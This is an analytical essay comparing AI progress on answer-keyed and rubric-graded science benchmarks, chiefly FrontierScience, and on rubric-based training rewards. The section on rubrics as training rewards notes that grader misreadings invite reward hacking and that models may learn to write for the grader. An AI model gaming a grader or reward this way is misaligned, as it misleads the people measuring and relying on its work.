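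OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) that it would have preferred human experts as graders but could not use them at this scale. Wang and colleagues report that the model grader's marks did not differ meaningfully from human marks when both used the rubric, but they still expect the Research track to be noisier than the Olympiad track.

According to the technology site Dataconomy, the first scores were 77.1% on the Olympiad track and 25.2% on the Research track for GPT-5.2, and 71.4% and 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5, released four months before GPT-5.2, had already reached 25% on the Research track, and that GPT-5.1, released in between, did worse. Over the same period, OpenAI's scores on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from about 85% to 92%, while its best score on the Research track, which is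 graded with a rubric, stayed at about 25%.

Then the Research track started to move. *Apodex 1.1* gives these scores, some of them taken from other developers:

| System | Research track |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July 2026 version | 55.0% |
| Apodex 1.1, one agent | 55.0% |
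| Apodex 1.1, team of agents | 63.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top GPQA Diamond score on Vals AI's list, 95.5%, but passed only 10 of these 60 questions. A very high score on GPQA Diamond is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will do on them.

The best score on the Research track rose by 38 points in about eight months, while the best Olympiad score rose much less. In *Argus*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) reported 80.0% on the Olympiad track in May, the highest among the systems they compared but only 3 points above GPT-5.2. Their system sends out several search agents and has another agent assemble the evidence. Starting with eight search agents instead of one added 11.8 points on the Research track, compared with an average of 7.2 across their eight tests.

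Several things make the recent Research scores look better than the first ones. OpenAI ran its models without web access, while the Apodex system could search and run code. The questions have been public since December 2025. The Apodex team also turns its model's errors on benchmarks into new training tasks, so the model may have practised on similar questions. The track has only 60 questions, so a score of 63.3% (38 correct) has a standard error of about 6 points, and the agent team's 8-point lead over the single agent is five questions.

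Wang and colleagues did not measure how well human experts do on either track, but some comparison is possible on the real olympiads. According to *ScienceArena*, the best models beat the human winner's score on the 2023 biology olympiad, which has fixed answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 physics olympiad, slightly above the best human. On the 2025 chemistry olympiad, where graders mark the steps, the best model scored 48.95 out of 60 and the human winner 57.1. These results fit the thesis that models do better where answers are easier to check, though models also struggle with chemistry's structural diagrams, which may have lowered their score there.

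### What a pass mark does to the scores

An answer on the Research track needs seven points out of ten to pass, which makes scores rise faster than the quality of the answers. If a rubric has ten items worth one point each, and a model earns each point independently with probability p, its chance of passing is the probability that it earns at least seven points.

| Chance of earning each point | Average rubric score | Share of answers that pass |
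|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 60% | 6 | 38% |
| 70% | 7 | 65% |

Some questions are harder than others, and the points on a rubric depend on one another, but the simple model still fits the one case with both an average score and a pass rate. Apodex 1.1 averaged 6.7 points working alone and 6.9 as a team. The simple model predicts pass rates of 57% and 62%, and the actual rates were 55.0% and 63.3%.

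The same calculation in reverse gives GPT-5.2 an average of about 5.4 points. The rise in the pass rate from 25.2% to 63.3% therefore corresponds to a rise in the average score from 5.4 to 6.9 points, or 15% of the marks. That is a solid gain for eight months, but far smaller than the 38-percentage-point rise in the pass rate suggests. GPT-5.2's answers were also better than its 25% pass rate implies, since they earned more than half the marks on average.

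Random errors by the grader have a smaller effect. If GPT-5 marked one answer in five a point too high and another one in five a point too low, the pass rate in the first row of the table would rise by about 2 points and the rate in the last row would fall by about 1, so the measured gain would shrink slightly. A grader that was consistently too generous to long or confident answers would distort the results more, because it would raise the scores of models that write that way.

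Percentages also make it hard to compare gains on two tracks that start so far apart. The odds of a pass, the share of answers that pass divided by the share that fail, are a better guide. When GPT-5.2 thought for longer, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad track, which multiplied its odds by about 1.6, and from 18% to 25% on the Research track, which multiplied them by about 1.5. Longer thinking therefore seems to help about as much on the Research track's rubric-graded questions as on the Olympiad track, although OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse on the rubric-graded questions at its high setting than at medium.

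A rubric for an open-ended question is also partly an answer key. On one physics question about waves in a plasma, most of the points go to answers that contain a particular formula. An expert worked out the result in advance and split it into parts that a grader can look for. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) points out that on FrontierScience and similar tests, the expected result already exists when the makers write the question. It proposes testing models on unsolved problems in theoretical science.

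### Work that only experts can judge

AI has progressed quickly on mathematical proofs, which have no stored answer to match but can be checked by a mathematician who has never seen them before. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human contestants' solutions. *Apodex 1.1* reports that the developers' previous system earned 12.5 of the 42 points on that year's problems and the new one 36.5, where 35 wins a gold medal. In research mathematics, mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186, according to OpenAI, which published the proof. Companies naturally announce their successes, so this result does not show how often the model succeeds.

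Results are weaker where experts have to weigh the evidence for a claim. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. Agents can constantly check whether their code runs, but they have no similar check on whether a conclusion is convincing. This fits the checkability thesis, but the study has only two cases, both from AI research rather than natural science. Researchers judging work on their own question may also be hard to persuade that another approach is as good as theirs.

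Tests of laboratory skill mostly rely on answer keys. LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions on topics such as the biological literature and DNA sequences. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, and each question requires the candidate to pick every correct statement from a set. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Much of the knowledge tested is the kind people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Models can evidently acquire some of it, but the test still depends on experts agreeing on the answers beforehand.

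In laboratory work, the result of the experiment shows who is right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with the help of language models and the others with only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core of the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

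The trial measures how much the models helped novices, not how skilled the models are. A model may give correct instructions that a novice carries out badly, or the novice may not know what to ask. About nine people finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The models date from mid-2025, so the result does not apply directly to 2026 models.

### Rubrics as training rewards

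Developers can also use rubrics in training. A language model grades each attempt against the rubric's criteria, and its grade replaces the 1 or 0 that a program would assign using an answer key. The thesis therefore has to account for tasks that become gradable when developers pay an expert, or prompt a model, to write down what a good answer contains.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* and *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* both found that rubric training raises GPQA Diamond scores. These gains show that the training transfers to a test with an answer key, but not that it makes a model better at open-ended research.

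Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared rubric rewards with rewards from an answer key in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They trained a vision-language model, which reads images and text, on three collections of questions and averaged its scores over 15 tests.

| Training collection | Rewards from answer keys | Rewards from rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
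| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubrics did better in all three comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The tests cover mathematics, charts, documents and counting rather than research tasks, and a program could check the answers at least in part. Yu and colleagues also chose each model's best version by its average score on the same 15 tests, which inflates the scores in both columns.

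Their explanation of when rubrics fail bears on science as well. A grader's misreading of a rubric only adds noise to a test score, but in training it invites reward hacking. Yu and colleagues therefore let a program do as much of the marking as possible. A language model pulls the relevant value out of the answer without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. A language model judges only the criteria that resist this treatment. The reward is

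R = m · (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)

where s is the score on each criterion, w its weight, and m is 0 if the answer fails an essential criterion or breaks a rule of format, and 1 otherwise. Without m, a model could make up for a wrong conclusion by collecting points on minor items.

Developers are building similar systems for scientific work:

- *ScienceBuddy* (2026) describes a system that derives both the tasks and their rubrics from records of researchers working with an AI assistant, and uses the rubric scores as rewards.
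- *SciLENS* (2026) describes training in which one part of the rubric compares the final answer with a stored one, while another judges whether the model broke the question down sensibly.
- *Sage-A1.5* (2026) uses a model's own web research to generate open questions with criteria. A language model then scores reports on those questions, and the developers train on the reports that pass.

The Apodex results give some indication of what such methods can do, though the report does not isolate their effect. The smaller Apodex model's score on FrontierScience's Research track rose from 25.0% (15 questions) in version 1.0 to 45.0% (27 questions) in version 1.1, with the same simple setup. The team used rubric scores to select some of the worked examples in its training data, but it also changed its reinforcement learning and the range of tasks.

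This kind of success makes progress harder to measure. Models trained by having a language model mark their answers against rubrics will have practised the format of FrontierScience's Research track, which GPT-5 marks, just as R1 had practised GPQA's format. They may learn to cover every point a rubric is likely to contain and to state each one plainly enough for a grader to find. This is partly good scientific writing and partly exam technique, and a pass rate does not show how much of each a model has learned.

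### Why the easily graded tests are full

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a familiar kind of test no longer works. These tests are text-only, easy to grade, short enough for experts to finish in several hours, and easier for experts than for models. GPQA is the paper's main example of a test that is now saturated. Epoch AI expects test makers to find plenty of room for improvement if they give up any one of these four properties.

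The tests that saturated first were easy to grade, but they had the other properties too, so the argument gives the checkability thesis less support than it seems to. Some of Epoch AI's examples are easy to grade and still unsaturated. Its staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of flat-pack furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right, although anyone with the key can mark the answers at once. Epoch AI also has a collection of mathematics problems that nobody has solved, though a program can check any proposed solution.

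Differences in task length alone could produce much of the gap between FrontierScience's two tracks. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right, and gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete 77% of five-step tasks and 25% of 27-step tasks, which match GPT-5.2's scores on the two tracks. If the model improves to 98% per step, it will complete 90% of the short tasks and 58% of the long ones. Scores on the long tasks start much lower and then rise by more points, even though the example assumes no difference in how easy the tasks are to grade. The example is artificial, since a rubric does not require every step to be right.

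The table puts the science tests in order, from the easiest to grade to the hardest.

| Task | Who or what marks it | Early score | Latest score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | Program with a key | 39% (2023) | 96% (September 2026) | Uncertain, because experts' answers decided which questions stayed in |
| Humanity's Last Exam (short answers, some options) | Grader with a key | Under 10% (January 2025) | 65%, with tools (September 2026) | No standard figure |
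| FrontierScience, Olympiad (short answers) | GPT-5 with a key | 77% (December 2025) | 80% (May 2026) | Not measured |
| Terminal-Bench Science (work on a computer) | Program | 22% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 65% (September 2026) | None in OpenAI's table |
| FrontierScience, Research (written analysis) | GPT-5 with a rubric | 25% (December 2025) | 63%, with tools (August 2026) | Not measured |
| Unpublished research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | The original authors | 0 of 2 (July 2026) | No later result | The authors' own papers |

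The gains depend heavily on each test's starting score and how long ago it was recorded, so they do not shrink steadily down the table. The gain in one row is a poor guide to the gain in another.

### The closest thing to a fair test

FrontierScience comes closest to a controlled comparison in science, because OpenAI built both tracks, in the same three sciences, and used the same model to grade them. But the tasks on the two tracks differ greatly in length. OpenAI also discarded from both tracks the questions that its own models handled well, which may have lowered one set of scores more than the other. The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues controlled more, since only the source of the reward differed, but it covered competition mathematics.

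Every model with published scores on both tracks did far better on the exact-answer questions, which supports the checkability thesis. The trend since December 2025 does not support it, because Research scores have risen by about 15% of the marks, if the estimate from the pass rates is right. Olympiad scores rose 3 points over a shorter period, with less room to rise. A rubric written by an expert therefore seems to be enough for fast progress, even when no program can mark the answer.

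The comparison cannot show what happens when nobody has written down the answer in any form. Kirgis and colleagues' two rejected papers and OpenAI's result on prime numbers are about the only cases of that kind here, and they support opposite conclusions.

OpenAI could sharpen the comparison without writing new questions, because it holds back more than 500 FrontierScience questions to detect leaks. It could run its models from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra on the unpublished questions from both tracks, under the same conditions and without web access, and report average rubric points beside the pass rates. If exact-answer scores pulled ahead when reasoning models arrived, and rubric scores followed only after developers began training on rubrics, that would be much stronger evidence for the thesis than anything published so far.
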